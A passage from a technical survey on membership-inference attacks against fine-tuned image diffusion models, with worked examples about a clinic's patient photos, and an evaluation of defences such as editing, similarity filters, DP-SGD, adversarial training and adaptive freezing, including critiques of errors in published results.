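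The paper says the user shares "a few" reference photos but doesn't give a number, and it reports no error bars. If there were five, each would count for a fifth of the average leakage, and a membership test's measured true-positive rate could only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. Detecting none of the five would still be compatible with an underlying rate of up to 52%, by the Clopper–Pearson interval.

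Adding non-members would make the estimate of the false-positive rate more precise, but it wouldn't improve the estimate of the true-positive rate. To improve that, an auditor has to fine-tune many generators, each on a different set of five photos, and pool the results. A hundred generators would give 500 members. Results for the five photos used to fine-tune the same generator are correlated, so the auditor should resample whole generators when calculating the confidence interval.

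### Which version of the photo is the member?

Suppose the clinic edits each photo $x$ into a version $e(x)$ by painting over everything except the lesion and the skin around it, then fine-tunes on the edited versions. Strictly speaking, the member is $e(x)$, because that is the file in the training set. But an insurer usually holds $x$, and the patient wants to know whether the clinic used the photo in any form.

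The clinic can test both versions against the same released images. It must also edit the non-member photos by the same rule, because otherwise the attack could succeed just by detecting the paint.

The two tests can give quite different results. Here are two photos with invented numbers, for an attack that averages the similarity of the kept and the painted-over regions to the closest released image:

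| | Member, patterned bedsheet | Non-member, plain wall |
|---|---|---|
| Kept region | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Painted-over region, original photo | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Average, original photo | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Painted-over region, edited photo | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average, edited photo | 0.925 | 0.875 |

The member scores higher with the edited photos, as it should, but the non-member scores higher with the originals because its plain wall happens to look more like paint than the member's bedsheet does. The painted-over region carries no information about membership, so in the original photos it only adds noise.

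The normal-curve model from the metrics section gives an idea of the size of this effect. Let $\mu$ be the gap between members and non-members in the edited test, in standard deviations, and suppose the painted-over region adds independent noise $r$ times as large as the existing spread. The gap in the original test is then

$$\mu_{\text{original}} = \frac{\mu_{\text{edited}}}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}.$$

With $\mu_{\text{edited}} = 1$ and $r = 2$, the AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.62, and the TPR at 1% FPR falls from 9.2% to 3.0%. The generator and the released images are the same in both tests.

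This fall offers no protection if the attacker can repeat the edit. When the editing rule is public and involves no randomness, anyone with $x$ can produce $e(x)$, so the best attack on the originals is at least as strong as the best attack on the edited copies. Replacing the background with a randomly generated one would prevent the attacker from repeating the edit exactly, but they could still crop the photo to the lesion. A cautious owner therefore reports the higher of the two scores.

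A low score on the original photo also doesn't show whether the generator copies objects that the edit kept. Suppose the skin around one lesion includes a tattoo. The generator could reproduce that tattoo in fifty released images without any of them resembling the whole photo. The membership attack might then miss the patient, even though a friend who knows the tattoo would recognise it.

The owner can check for this by running the attack on crops of each kept object, from members and from comparable non-members. Crops of the removed objects are a useful control. Their AUC should be close to 0.5, and a higher figure suggests that the edit left traces. A single score for the whole photo is not enough because leakage can differ widely between objects. In SpinML's results, with the bottle as text and the bedroom raw, mutual information was 0.24% for the bottle and 99.99% for the bedroom.

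### Recognising someone after the edit

Whether a photo shows a recognisable person does not determine whether a membership attack on it will succeed. A close-up of a mole may identify nobody, but an insurer with the same close-up could find out that the clinic used it for training. An edited photo may show a recognisable person even if no membership attack works on the generator trained with it. A membership attacker must already have the photo, but someone can recognise the person in it just by knowing what they look like, what they wear or what they keep on the bedside table.

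Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026), in *Contrastive Privacy*, test recognisability by comparing pairs of photos that show the same person. If an edit has removed the person's identity from both photos, the edited version of photo $x$ should be closer to the edited version of photo $y$ than to the original $y$. If it is closer to the original, then something that the edit took out of $y$ is still present in $x$. The size of the failure is

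$$v(x,y) = \max\{0,\; D(e(x), e(y)) - D(e(x), y)\},$$

where $D$ is one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings. If the edited $x$ is 0.50 from the original $y$ and 0.60 from the edited $y$, the failure is 0.10. With embeddings $E$ of length one, the difference inside the brackets equals

$$E(e(x)) \cdot \left[E(y) - E(e(y))\right].$$

The bracket represents what the edit removed from $y$, and the product measures how much of it the edited $x$ still contains. A collection's score, called its resolution, is the largest failure over all pairs, and zero is the best score. A single badly edited photo can therefore determine the score, whereas SpinML's averages could hide it.

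Seven models edited 30 photos of Leonardo DiCaprio to black out whatever revealed his identity. Some runs gave the model a list of things to remove, written by one of the researchers or by a language model, and others stated only the goal. Labels beginning with iGPT, iGEM and FLX stand for image models from the GPT, Gemini and FLUX families, and SAM3 is a model that finds named objects in a picture. Usefulness is the similarity between the photos before and after editing.

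| Editing model | Resolution, handwritten list | Usefulness | Resolution, goal only | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT15 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| iGPT1m | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| iGEM3p | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| iGEM31f | 0 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| FLX2p | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| FLX2d | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| SAM3 | 0 | 0.58 | – | – |

With the same handwritten list, the resolution ranged from 0 to 0.45, and larger or newer models had no clear advantage. For scale, when Bissias and colleagues ran a similar comparison on photos of dogs and cats, 95% of the pairs gave a value of 0.246 or less. Each result in the table except SAM3's is the best of three runs, so an owner who edits a collection once may do worse.

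A person may still be recognisable in photos with a resolution of zero. In one photo that iGEM31f edited using the handwritten list, the words "Leonardo DiCaprio" are still legible behind the blacked-out faces, but the embedding model EVA missed them. The researcher had also refined the list by checking EVA's score on these same photos, so the edits may have been tuned to what EVA misses. When the team scored 94 edited collections with EVA and two other embedding models, 4, 11 and 2 collections scored zero, respectively, and none scored zero with all three.

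A high resolution can also be a false alarm. In one pair, the failure occurred because the editing model had hidden a woman in one photo but left her face visible in the other. In other pairs, the model had blacked out nearly all of one picture.

Patients are a harder case than film stars because a general embedding model has not been trained on pictures of them. The researchers simulated this with 100 generated pictures of an invented child. With the head and skin hidden, the standard model gave a resolution of zero. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of the child, the same edited pictures gave 0.148. Hiding the clothes as well returned the resolution to zero. A clinic that blurs faces and checks the result with an off-the-shelf model could therefore miss that a patient's distinctive jacket still identifies them.

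### Rejecting images that resemble a training photo

Filtering leaves the training photos alone and removes generated images that look too much like them. The usual filter turns every picture into an embedding $f$ and rejects a generated image $s$ if

$$\max_i\; \text{sim}\left(f(s), f(x_i)\right) > \tau,$$

where the $x_i$ are the training photos. The owner can set $\tau$ as Dar and colleagues did for copied scans, at the level that only 5% of real photos from outside the training set exceed.

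In *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Consistency*, Koeken, Ziller and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter, which other researchers had designed for heart ultrasound videos, on chest X-rays. Its encoder learns to place pictures of the same patient close together and those of different patients far apart, and it did this almost perfectly on held-out pairs of X-rays (AUC 0.9993). They tested two versions, one that worked on the pixels and one that worked on the compressed arrays that a latent diffusion model uses. The table shows how often each version flagged real X-rays.

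| X-rays shown to the filter | Compared with | Pixels | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New X-rays of training patients | All training X-rays | 88.5% | 75.8% |
| New X-rays of training patients | Closest X-ray of the same patient | 59.8% | 8.7% |
| New X-rays of training patients | Average over the same patient's X-rays | 24.2% | 0.9% |
| X-rays of patients outside the training set | All training X-rays | 84.3% | 76.8% |

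The filters flagged patients outside the training set about as often as patients in it, and the compressed version flagged outside patients slightly more often. As tests of whether a patient was in the training set, the filters had balanced accuracies of 52.1% and, for the compressed version, 49.5%. Most of the correct flags were also correct by luck, since they disappeared when the filter could compare an X-ray only with others of the same patient. The filters would have flagged about 5% of the outside patients' X-rays if these had resembled the X-rays used to set the threshold. The two groups of X-rays, or the training sets used for the comparison, probably differed in some way.

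The team then tried to produce near-copies by giving the generator the exact captions from its training data. They matched 8,656 of the resulting images to the patient behind the caption, and the filter let 775 (9%) of these through. Not all 775 were near-copies, but a manual check found many pairs that looked alike, with details that could identify the patient.

The filter's decisions also depended on chance. Koeken and colleagues trained ten filters that differed only in their random seed and ran them on the same 100,000 generated images. The paper gives two conflicting sets of counts, but in both, the ten filters agreed on fewer than half of the images. For 72,466 images, no two of the compressed-image filters picked the same patient as the closest match. These results show that a near-perfect score on pairs of real X-rays is weak evidence of how a filter will treat generated ones. The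 experiments covered only one generator and one type of scan, so the findings may not apply to every filter.

### Eye images and a threshold that adapts

A fixed threshold treats two very different situations alike. A generated eye that resembles hundreds of real eyes points to nobody, while one that is equally close to a single real eye may give that person away. Uschmann, Spreckelsen and Festag (2026), in *Ensuring data protection for eye images*, therefore compare the closest match with the runners-up. Let $d_{(1)}$ be the distance from the generated image to the closest real photo and $d_{(l)}$ the distance to the $l$-th closest. The filter accepts the image only if

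$$d_{(l)} \le (1+r)\,d_{(1)}.$$

The filter uses $l = 60$ and $r = 0.17$, so an image passes only if at least 60 real photos are within 1.17 times its distance to the closest one. An image at 0.20 from its closest match and 0.23 from the sixtieth passes, because the limit is $1.17 \times 0.20 = 0.234$. An image at 0.05 from its closest match and 0.20 from the sixtieth fails, because its limit is about 0.059.

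Stable Diffusion v1.5 was fine-tuned on 2,000 photos from a collection covering 704 students, then used to generate 2,000 synthetic eye images. The filter compared these images with one photo of each eye of each student and rejected 1,348 of the synthetic ones, about two thirds.

The paper reports that the filter detects over 97% of privacy threats, but the researchers measured this on rotated, flipped and cropped copies of the real photos rather than on synthetic images. They also chose $l$ and $r$ because those values did well on the altered copies. The result shows that the filter recognises a real photo after simple changes, but it doesn't show whether the filter would catch a generated eye that combines one student's iris with another's eyelids. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for people outside the collection and no membership test on the 652 images that passed.

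The choice of encoder also matters. Uschmann and colleagues use a general vision model that mostly compares large patterns and pose, whereas the fine texture of the iris identifies a person. When 24 optometry students tried to pick the real photo closest to a synthetic one, they did no better than chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's distances may not match what people see.

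Filtering also reduced realism. The accepted images had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 82.6 from the real photos, compared with 51.3 for the rejected ones (lower means more alike). Part of that gap may come from the sizes of the two sets, because the measure tends to be higher for smaller samples.

### The distance to the closest record as a privacy score

Owners often cite a large average distance to the closest record as evidence that a synthetic dataset is private. This distance is how far each synthetic image is from the nearest training photo. The objection to fixed thresholds applies here too, since a small distance may just reflect that all chest X-rays look alike. An average also hides rare copies. If one image in 3,000 is an exact copy and the others are all 0.30 from their closest match, the average is 0.2999.

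Comparing with held-out photos removes the effect of ordinary resemblance. The owner takes equal numbers of training photos $x_i$ and comparable held-out photos $h_j$, and computes the share of the $m$ synthetic images that are closer to a training photo:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[\min_i d(s_k, x_i) < \min_j d(s_k, h_j)\right]$$

Without leakage, this share should be about 50%. But it is an average over everyone, so it can miss the leak of one patient's photo. If 50 of 3,000 images were copies of that photo, the share would rise from 50% to only about 50.8%, well within the sampling error of 1.8 percentage points. A membership attack would find the 50 copies because it starts from the patient's photo.

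### Why a filtered release can still leak

Deleting the closest matches removes only the most visible part of the signal, because many of the extra images a generator makes near a member fall outside the filter's cutoff. Suppose the filter deletes every image within a certain distance of a member. In the next band out, the member has 60 images on average, compared with 50 if the same photo were a non-member. These counts have a standard deviation of about 7.4, so the gap is 1.35 standard deviations. Even with no near-copies in the release, an attacker who knew how many images to expect around each photo would reach an AUC of about 0.83 and catch about 16% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

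The filter can also reveal membership itself, because it removes generated images that are close to members but not those close to non-members. An attacker who knows the encoder and the threshold can check whether any released image falls within the threshold of a candidate photo. If one does, the candidate was not on the filter's list. If a non-member would have $\lambda$ such images on average, the chance that it has none is $e^{-\lambda}$.

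This reveals little when the release is small. If the clinic has 450 training photos, it might set the threshold so that 5% of outside photos would exceed it. Assuming generated images are spread like real ones, a release of 3,000 gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.34, and 71% of non-members also have empty surroundings. With 40,000 images, $\lambda$ is about 4.6 and only 1% of non-members have empty surroundings. Flagging every photo with empty surroundings would then catch all the members at a 1% false-positive rate. For ordinary-looking photos, a smaller release is enough, because more generated images fall near them.

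After filtering, members may be further from the released images than non-members are, so in the clinic's audit an attack based on the closest image can have an AUC well below 0.5. An AUC of 0.3 doesn't show that the images are safe, because an attacker can reverse the rule and get 0.7. The clinic also has to keep the audit's non-members off the filter's list. Otherwise the filter removes images close to either group, and the audit can't detect the difference in distance between them.

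### Removing the most exposed photos

An owner could instead find the training photos that the attack identifies most easily, drop them, and fine-tune again. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *Curation Leaks*, tried this in a different setting. Their private photos never train a model or pass through a generator. They only help to choose which public images a model will train on. In one method, each public image $z$ gets a score equal to its similarity to the closest private photo,

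$$\text{score}(z) = \max_i \cos\left(f(z), f(x_i)\right),$$

and the developer keeps the images with the highest scores. A similarity filter computes the same quantity but throws the high scorers away.

Even this indirect use of the photos leaked information about which ones were in the private set. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who saw the scores of 12.8 million public images identified 98.4% of the private photos at a 1% false-positive rate. Part of the evidence is the same kind of gap that a filter leaves. If a public image is more similar to a candidate photo than its score allows, the candidate can't have been in the private set. The attack also worked when the attacker saw only which public images the developer had kept, though only for private photos that had affected the choice. The attacker had to know the whole public pool, whereas the clinic's rejected images stay private.

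The researchers then removed the most exposed 5% of 5,000 private photos and repeated the selection and the attack. The attack became considerably more successful on the remaining photos, but only marginally more successful when they removed a random 5% instead. The exposed photos had been the closest match for 31.1% of the public images. After their removal, other private photos became the closest match for those images, and more than 80% of the remaining photos became easier to identify.

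A second selection method averages over all the private photos, so no photo can take another's place in this way. With this method, the AUC was 0.940 after removing the most exposed photos and 0.944 after removing random ones. Both were higher than before any were removed, because each remaining photo had more weight in the smaller set.

The sharp rise in the first method may not carry over to the clinic, because a diffusion model doesn't assign each image to one closest photo. The effect of a smaller set probably will, since generators trained on fewer photos leak more about each. Wahdany and colleagues also calculated the attack's score if they had left the exposed photos out of the results without repeating the selection. The clinic could make that calculation in a minute from its old audit, but the result would apply to a generator that had still trained on those photos. To learn whether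 the removal helped, the clinic has to fine-tune again without them and attack the new images.

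## How fine-tuning, sampling and privacy training change the score

An owner who has to fine-tune again can also change how the generator learns and how it makes pictures. Chung and colleagues report the widest set of image-only measurements of these changes. They varied one setting per method over five values and averaged two runs. They measured how useful the synthetic images were by training a classifier on them. For faces, the classifier recognised three attributes (male, smiling and young). Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.886 when the classifier was trained on the real photos instead.

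### Image-to-image strength

For this test, Chung and colleagues trained a diffusion model from scratch and used it to redraw photos with SDEdit. On the original DDPM noise schedule, a strength of 0.6 leaves about 16% of the photo's contrast, 0.8 leaves 4%, and 1.0 leaves 0.6%.

Sixteen per cent is more than it sounds. The noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so averaging over a block of 16 by 16 pixels shrinks it sixteenfold, and the broad layout of the photo stands out clearly. The generator then fills in detail around that layout. Leakage should therefore fall as the strength rises, and on CelebA faces it did:

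| Strength | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.839 ± 0.062 | 25.2% ± 12.1 | 0.843 |
| 0.7 | 0.794 ± 0.105 | 20.5% ± 13.3 | 0.840 |
| 0.8 | 0.743 ± 0.126 | 16.8% ± 12.9 | 0.842 |
| 0.9 | 0.672 ± 0.132 | 11.9% ± 8.5 | 0.824 |
| 1.0 | 0.646 ± 0.096 | 8.9% ± 5.4 | 0.800 |

At full strength, almost nothing of a photo passes directly into its redrawn version, so the remaining leakage probably comes from the network's weights. Usefulness hardly changed up to a strength of 0.8 and then dropped.

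The plus-or-minus figures are large because the two runs gave very different results. If each is half the gap between the runs, one run caught 37.3% of members at a strength of 0.6 and the other caught 13.1%. At full strength the figures were 14.3% and 3.5%, so the higher figure at 1.0 was slightly above the lower one at 0.6. But if the same half of the data leaked more at both strengths, the TPR fell substantially in both runs. The drop is therefore more credible than any single value. Zhao and Zhang's experiment also supports it, since their attack caught many more members when the generator redrew private photos than when it worked from text alone.

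On chest X-rays, the strength made no difference to the image attack, whose AUC stayed between 0.51 and 0.54. This is weak evidence of safety, because attacks on classifiers trained on the same images reached AUCs of 0.74 to 0.82.

### Faults in the published tables

The five average AUCs in the table above also appear, to the third decimal, in the table for skin lesions, which looks like another copying error. The image-attack AUCs repeat in the same way for the GAN, the VAE and DP-Sinkhorn, a differentially private generator that doesn't use diffusion. The classifier-attack AUCs are duplicated for all nine generators, not just LoRA, for a total of 45 figures. For DP-Sinkhorn, the same five numbers appear in the AUC columns of both attacks on both datasets.

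The AUCs in the strength series were probably measured on faces. The TPR on faces falls from 25.2% to 8.9% as the AUC drops by 0.19. The TPR on skin lesions stays between 4.3% and 6.5%, which would be surprising if the AUC dropped that much. This is a guess from the pattern, and only the original scores could confirm or refute it.

There are other problems:

- The list of settings gives the strengths as 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, while the results run from 0.6 to 1.0. An owner shouldn't treat 0.8 as a tested threshold.
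- The 7.9% TPR for LoRA on skin lesions, which the paper's text highlights, isn't in the skin-lesion table. The row with the matching accuracy and classifier score is rank 64, where the TPR is 9.8%.
- On X-rays, the AUC of the attack on DP-Sinkhorn's classifier equals the classifier's own diagnostic AUC in all five rows.
- Ten X-ray rows have an image-attack AUC of 0.53 or less, yet their TPRs at 1% FPR run from 2.4% to 3.0%. The normal-curve model predicts at most 1.3%. A TPR of about 3% may be what this attack scores when it finds nothing.

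These faults are in the June 2025 version, and anyone quoting the figures should look for a corrected one. The TPR columns and the image-attack AUCs for LoRA and for the adversarially trained version below are safer to use, because they don't repeat between datasets.

### LoRA rank and guidance

A LoRA of rank $r$ adds $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ trainable numbers to a weight matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs. Going from rank 16 to rank 256 multiplies that count by 16, which leaves more room for details of single photos. Chung and colleagues found that the AUC rose on all three datasets:

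| Rank | Faces: AUC, TPR | Skin lesions: AUC, TPR | X-rays: AUC, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.741, 7.3% | 0.694, 8.6% | 0.618, 4.0% |
| 64 | 0.771, 7.3% | 0.700, 9.8% | 0.716, 10.2% |
| 256 | 0.823, 8.7% | 0.738, 8.7% | 0.859, 24.0% |

The TPR at 1% FPR rose clearly with rank only on X-rays. Usefulness was only slightly lower at the lowest rank. F1 on faces was 0.857 at rank 16 and 0.872 at rank 256, and accuracy on skin lesions was 0.720 and 0.744 at the same ranks. A clinic could reasonably start at rank 16 and raise it only if the pictures are too poor to use.

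To apply guidance, the network predicts the noise at each step with the prompt $c$ and without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference by a factor $w$:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

If the network has learned to associate a prompt with one training photo, a larger guidance scale $w$ should pull more pictures towards that photo. Chung and colleagues raised $w$ from 1.0 to 7.0 for textual inversion and found no trend in the true-positive rate (TPR), which stayed between 11.8% and 13.4% on faces and between 5.1% and 6.4% on X-rays. Textual inversion doesn't change the network's weights, so guidance has little memorised detail to amplify. The result may not hold for LoRA or DreamBooth.

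### Training-set size and number of passes

Training-set size has the clearest effect of any setting. The attacks by Matsumoto's team and by Pang and Wang both weakened sharply as the training set grew.

For training length, the useful quantity is the number of times the network processes each photo:

$$\text{passes} = \frac{\text{steps} \times \text{batch size}}{\text{number of photos}}$$

A model can train on each photo once or many times in the same number of steps, depending on the batch size and the number of photos. In *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned on four to six photos of an object for 250 steps with batches of four, which gives 1,000 views in total, or about 200 per photo. They also fine-tuned on FashionMNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing, for 7,500 steps with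 batches of eight, which gives one view per picture.

Halving the number of training photos while keeping the number of steps the same doubles both the passes over each photo and each photo's share of the loss. Bonnaire and colleagues found that set size matters even when the number of passes is equal. In their tests, copies appeared only after the pictures were already good, so stopping early can reduce leakage with little loss of image quality. A fine-tuned network may start producing good pictures, and then copies, much sooner.

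Chung and colleagues didn't include training length among their settings. A clinic can measure its effect with little extra computation by saving the generator at several points in one training run and attacking a few thousand images from each. It should choose the stopping point using one part of the audit photos and report the score on another, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually lower than the true score.

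### Sampling steps and images per photo

It is unclear whether using more sampling steps raises or lowers the score. With more steps, the sampler follows the learned distribution more closely, including any sharp peak around a training photo. Too few steps blur the images, which can hide a near-copy from the attack but also makes the images less useful. Chung and colleagues didn't vary this setting either. The number of steps actually run also depends on strength, so a sampler set to 50 steps at a strength of 0.6 typically runs only 30. An audit should use exactly the sampler and step count planned for the release.

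Chung and colleagues suggest that making three images per photo may dilute the memorisation of unusual photos. They based this on a test of individual risk in classifiers trained on the images, and they didn't vary the number of images. The suggestion can't be right as a general rule when the images themselves are released. If the generator stays the same and the owner adds two more images per photo, an attacker can ignore the extra ones, so the best attack can't get weaker. Extra images can dilute a leak only for someone who must use all of them, such as a developer who trains a classifier on the whole set.

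### Clipped and noised gradients

DP-SGD is the usual way to achieve differential privacy during training. For each photo $i$ in a batch $B$, the trainer computes a gradient $g_i$, the direction in which that photo would move the weights. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit $C$, adds the results, and then adds Gaussian noise:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{|B|}\left(\sum_{i \in B} g_i \min\left\{1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right\} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

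Clipping scales a gradient of length $5C$ down to $C$, so a photo of a rare lesion can move the weights no further than an ordinary photo can. The added noise then hides whether the photo contributed at all. An accounting rule adds up the privacy loss from every step to give the final $\varepsilon$.

With $d$ trainable weights, the noise has length about $\sigma C \sqrt{d}$, while the signal from one photo has length at most $C$. Training only a hundredth of the weights therefore cuts the length of the noise to a tenth. DP latent diffusion (DP-LDM) takes advantage of this by starting from a public generator and training only its attention modules on the private photos.

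*DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve differentially private methods on seven sensitive datasets. Some add noise to a summary of the photos, others during training and others during generation. At a strict $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, methods that add noise to a few summary features did better than those that add it to gradients, as the $\sqrt{d}$ above would suggest. Pre-training on public pictures helped mainly when they resembled the private ones.

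The benchmark's seven metrics measure the fidelity and usefulness of each method's images at a given privacy guarantee, not how well the images resist an attack. Gong and colleagues also found that researchers often picked their best classifier by its accuracy on the private test photos, which breaks the guarantee and inflates the accuracy. Two proper ways of choosing the classifier lowered accuracy by 1.33% and 4.48% at $\varepsilon = 1$. They also argue that one prominent method, DP-Promise, doesn't strictly satisfy differential privacy. An owner should therefore check how a developer calculated $\varepsilon$ before relying on it.

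### Training against an attacker

SMP-LoRA takes a different approach. During fine-tuning, an attack model learns to tell members from non-members, and the generator pays a penalty when the attack succeeds. In its general form, adversarial training of this kind solves

$$\min_\theta \left[L(\theta) + \lambda \max_A \text{gain}(A, \theta)\right],$$

where $L$ is the usual denoising loss, $A$ is the attack model and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. There is no mathematical guarantee. The generator learns to defeat the attack that it trained against, and a different attack may still work.

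These are Chung and colleagues' image-only results. Each cell gives the AUC, the TPR at 1% FPR and a measure of usefulness (F1 for faces, accuracy for skin lesions, diagnostic AUC for X-rays).

| Method | Faces | Skin lesions | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.771, 7.3%, 0.862 | 0.700, 9.8%, 0.740 | 0.716, 10.2%, 0.685 |
| DP-LDM, ε = 10 | 0.664, 7.0%, 0.816 | 0.664, 7.8%, 0.711 | 0.578, 3.5%, 0.677 |
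| DP-LDM, ε = 500 | 0.673, 8.8%, 0.837 | 0.663, 8.6%, 0.720 | 0.748, 10.7%, 0.678 |
| SMP-LoRA, λ = 1.0 | 0.680, 8.7%, 0.837 | 0.620, 5.7%, 0.701 | 0.988, 75.0%, 0.736 |
| SMP-LoRA, λ = 0.01 | 0.762, 24.3%, 0.851 | 0.738, 21.8%, 0.734 | 0.997, 94.2%, 0.751 |

Lowering $\varepsilon$ clearly reduced leakage only on X-rays. On faces and skin lesions, the attack had a lower AUC against DP-LDM than against plain LoRA but caught nearly as many members at 1% FPR, and changing $\varepsilon$ from 500 to 10 made little difference. The prompts may partly explain the leakage on faces. Chung and colleagues generated their pictures with conditions taken from the members, which for faces were automatic captions of the photos. A privacy guarantee on the training doesn't cover captions of private photos that the owner later uses as prompts. To keep the guarantee, an owner could write prompts without looking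 at the photos or take them from a public collection. The skin-lesion prompts were only disease names, so captions can't explain the leakage there.

Privacy training can also reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. In the skin-lesion test, the classifier trained on DP-LDM images was less accurate than one trained on real photos, by 2.0 percentage points for a group with lighter skin and 4.6 points for the group with the darkest skin. Few of the photos show very dark skin, so the second figure is uncertain.

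On faces with $\lambda = 1.0$, SMP-LoRA had an AUC of 0.680, lower than plain LoRA at any rank. Its TPR was 8.7%, while plain LoRA's ranged from 7.3% to 8.7%. The adversarial training made members and non-members harder to tell apart on average but gave the most exposed members no measurable extra protection.

The comparison with plain LoRA has another problem. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the penalty disappears and SMP-LoRA should behave like plain LoRA. But at $\lambda = 0.01$, the attack on SMP-LoRA identified 24.3% of members on faces and 21.8% on skin lesions, more than twice as many as with plain LoRA at any rank. Something else must differ between the two set-ups, perhaps the length of training. On X-rays, SMP-LoRA took 22.4 GPU hours and plain LoRA took 6.8, though some of SMP-LoRA's time was spent on the attack model.

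Comparing SMP-LoRA only with itself, at different values of $\lambda$, is fairer. On skin lesions, where the two runs agreed closely, raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1.0 cut the TPR from 21.8% to 5.7% and lowered accuracy by about three points, so the penalty probably works. On X-rays, though, the attack still identified 75.0% of members at the strongest setting, so it is hard to accept the paper's summary that SMP-LoRA strikes a strong balance between privacy and usefulness.

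### Adaptive Diffusion Freezing

A generator doesn't memorise equally at every noise level. Guo, Han and Wu (2026), in *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing*, use this to skip the parts of training that seem most likely to cause memorisation. Their method, from September 2026, has four steps:

1. Divide the training photos into $K$ equal subsets, ten by default.
2. Train normally for five passes, and record how far the loss falls for each subset at each noise level.
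3. Freeze some combinations of subset and noise level, choosing those with the largest falls more often. At each noise level, the same share $s$ of subsets is frozen, 30% by default.
4. Train the generator, leaving out the loss of every frozen combination.

With $m_{k,t} = 0$ for a frozen combination, $m_{k,t} = 1$ otherwise, and $\kappa(x_0)$ for the subset that contains photo $x_0$, the loss becomes

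$$\mathbb{E}\left[m_{\kappa(x_0),t}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2\right].$$

An owner should start the fourth step from the original weights, because a model that continues from the second step's weights keeps whatever it learned in those five ordinary passes.

Guo and colleagues tested the method with internal-access attacks only. The strongest, GSA, trains a classifier on the network's gradients. These are its results on generators trained from scratch on half of CIFAR-10, with image quality as the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better):

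| Defence | Image distance | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 0.858 | 23.9% |
| Adaptive freezing | 17.7 | 0.622 | 3.4% |
| DP-SGD | 22.1 | 0.745 | 9.1% |
| Penalty on large weights | 27.2 | 0.559 | 1.4% |
| Blanking out a square of each photo | 29.1 | 0.635 | 2.1% |
| Second model trained on filtered synthetic images | 55.2 | 0.548 | 1.3% |

Freezing preserved image quality and removed most of the membership signal, though some cruder defences removed more. It also worked better than freezing the same amount of training at random, so the choice of what to freeze seems to matter. But that choice relies on a rough measure, whose correlation with the attack's confidence about a member was 0.21, accounting for about 4% of the variation.

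The score also depends on the test. After freezing, a version of SecMI had an AUC of 0.553 in the main comparison, but 0.611 to 0.617 when the researchers repeated the training with different random subsets. The two tests may have frozen different shares of the data. An attack that knew which combinations were frozen did better than the standard GSA, but worse than GSA on an undefended generator.

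Attacks that use the model's internals are a demanding test for an owner who will release only images, but freezing gave only modest protection in the experiment closest to the clinic's case. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on COCO photos, freezing lowered GSA's AUC from 0.682 to 0.653. Each photo still contributes to training at most of the noise levels, and the method does not limit what an attack could learn about a particular patient.

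### Noise added once, after fine-tuning

DP-SGD adds noise at every step. Miao and colleagues, writing in October 2026, add it once, to the finished LoRA or text embedding. They first fine-tune 96 times on random resamples of the private photos, to see how much the result depends on which photos went in. If the result varies by $\lambda_i$ (its variance) along direction $i$, they add noise with variance

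$$e_i = \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\sum_j \sqrt{\lambda_j}}{2\beta}.$$

Directions that depend more on the photos get more noise. The noisy result then carries at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i/e_i = \beta$ nats of information about the whole training set (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The same limit applies to any pictures made with the noisy result. This is a form of PAC privacy, which limits how much a release helps an attacker reconstruct the private data.

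The limit is a poor guide to membership. To compare their method with DP, Miao and colleagues convert each $\varepsilon$ into a budget $\beta$. Ignoring $\delta$, the conversion is

$$\beta = \varepsilon\,\frac{e^\varepsilon - 1}{e^\varepsilon + 1},$$

or about 2.7 nats at $\varepsilon = 3$ and 10 nats at $\varepsilon = 10$. Learning for certain whether one photo was in the set, starting from even odds, takes only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. A budget of 2.7 nats is therefore enough to settle the membership of three people. Spread evenly over several hundred photos, it would reveal very little about each, but the guarantee doesn't require an even spread.

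As written, the procedure also doesn't provide the limit that the proof describes, because the proof uses the true variances and the procedure estimates them from 96 runs. Each text embedding in the face experiments has 768 numbers, but 96 runs can differ along at most 95 independent directions. Along the remaining 673 or more, the estimated variance is zero, so the formula adds no noise, even if the final embedding differs there from all 96. A LoRA has even more trainable numbers, so 96 runs would leave more directions without noise.

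Miao and colleagues measured how useful the synthetic images were, but ran no membership or reconstruction attack. The images were more useful than those from DP-SGD at the converted budgets. For microscope pictures of eight types of blood cell, a classifier trained on the synthetic images was right 26.4% of the time at $\varepsilon = 10$, compared with 14.1% for DP-SGD. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and both methods were close to that at $\varepsilon = 3$. An owner who wants to use this method should run an attack on the images and should not count the converted $\varepsilon$ as differential privacy.

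### Attribution decay

In August 2026, two MIT researchers reported that a generator trained on enough data may produce pictures that don't depend noticeably on any single training image, an effect they call attribution decay. Whether this proves that large generators don't leak membership depends on what the experiment compared.

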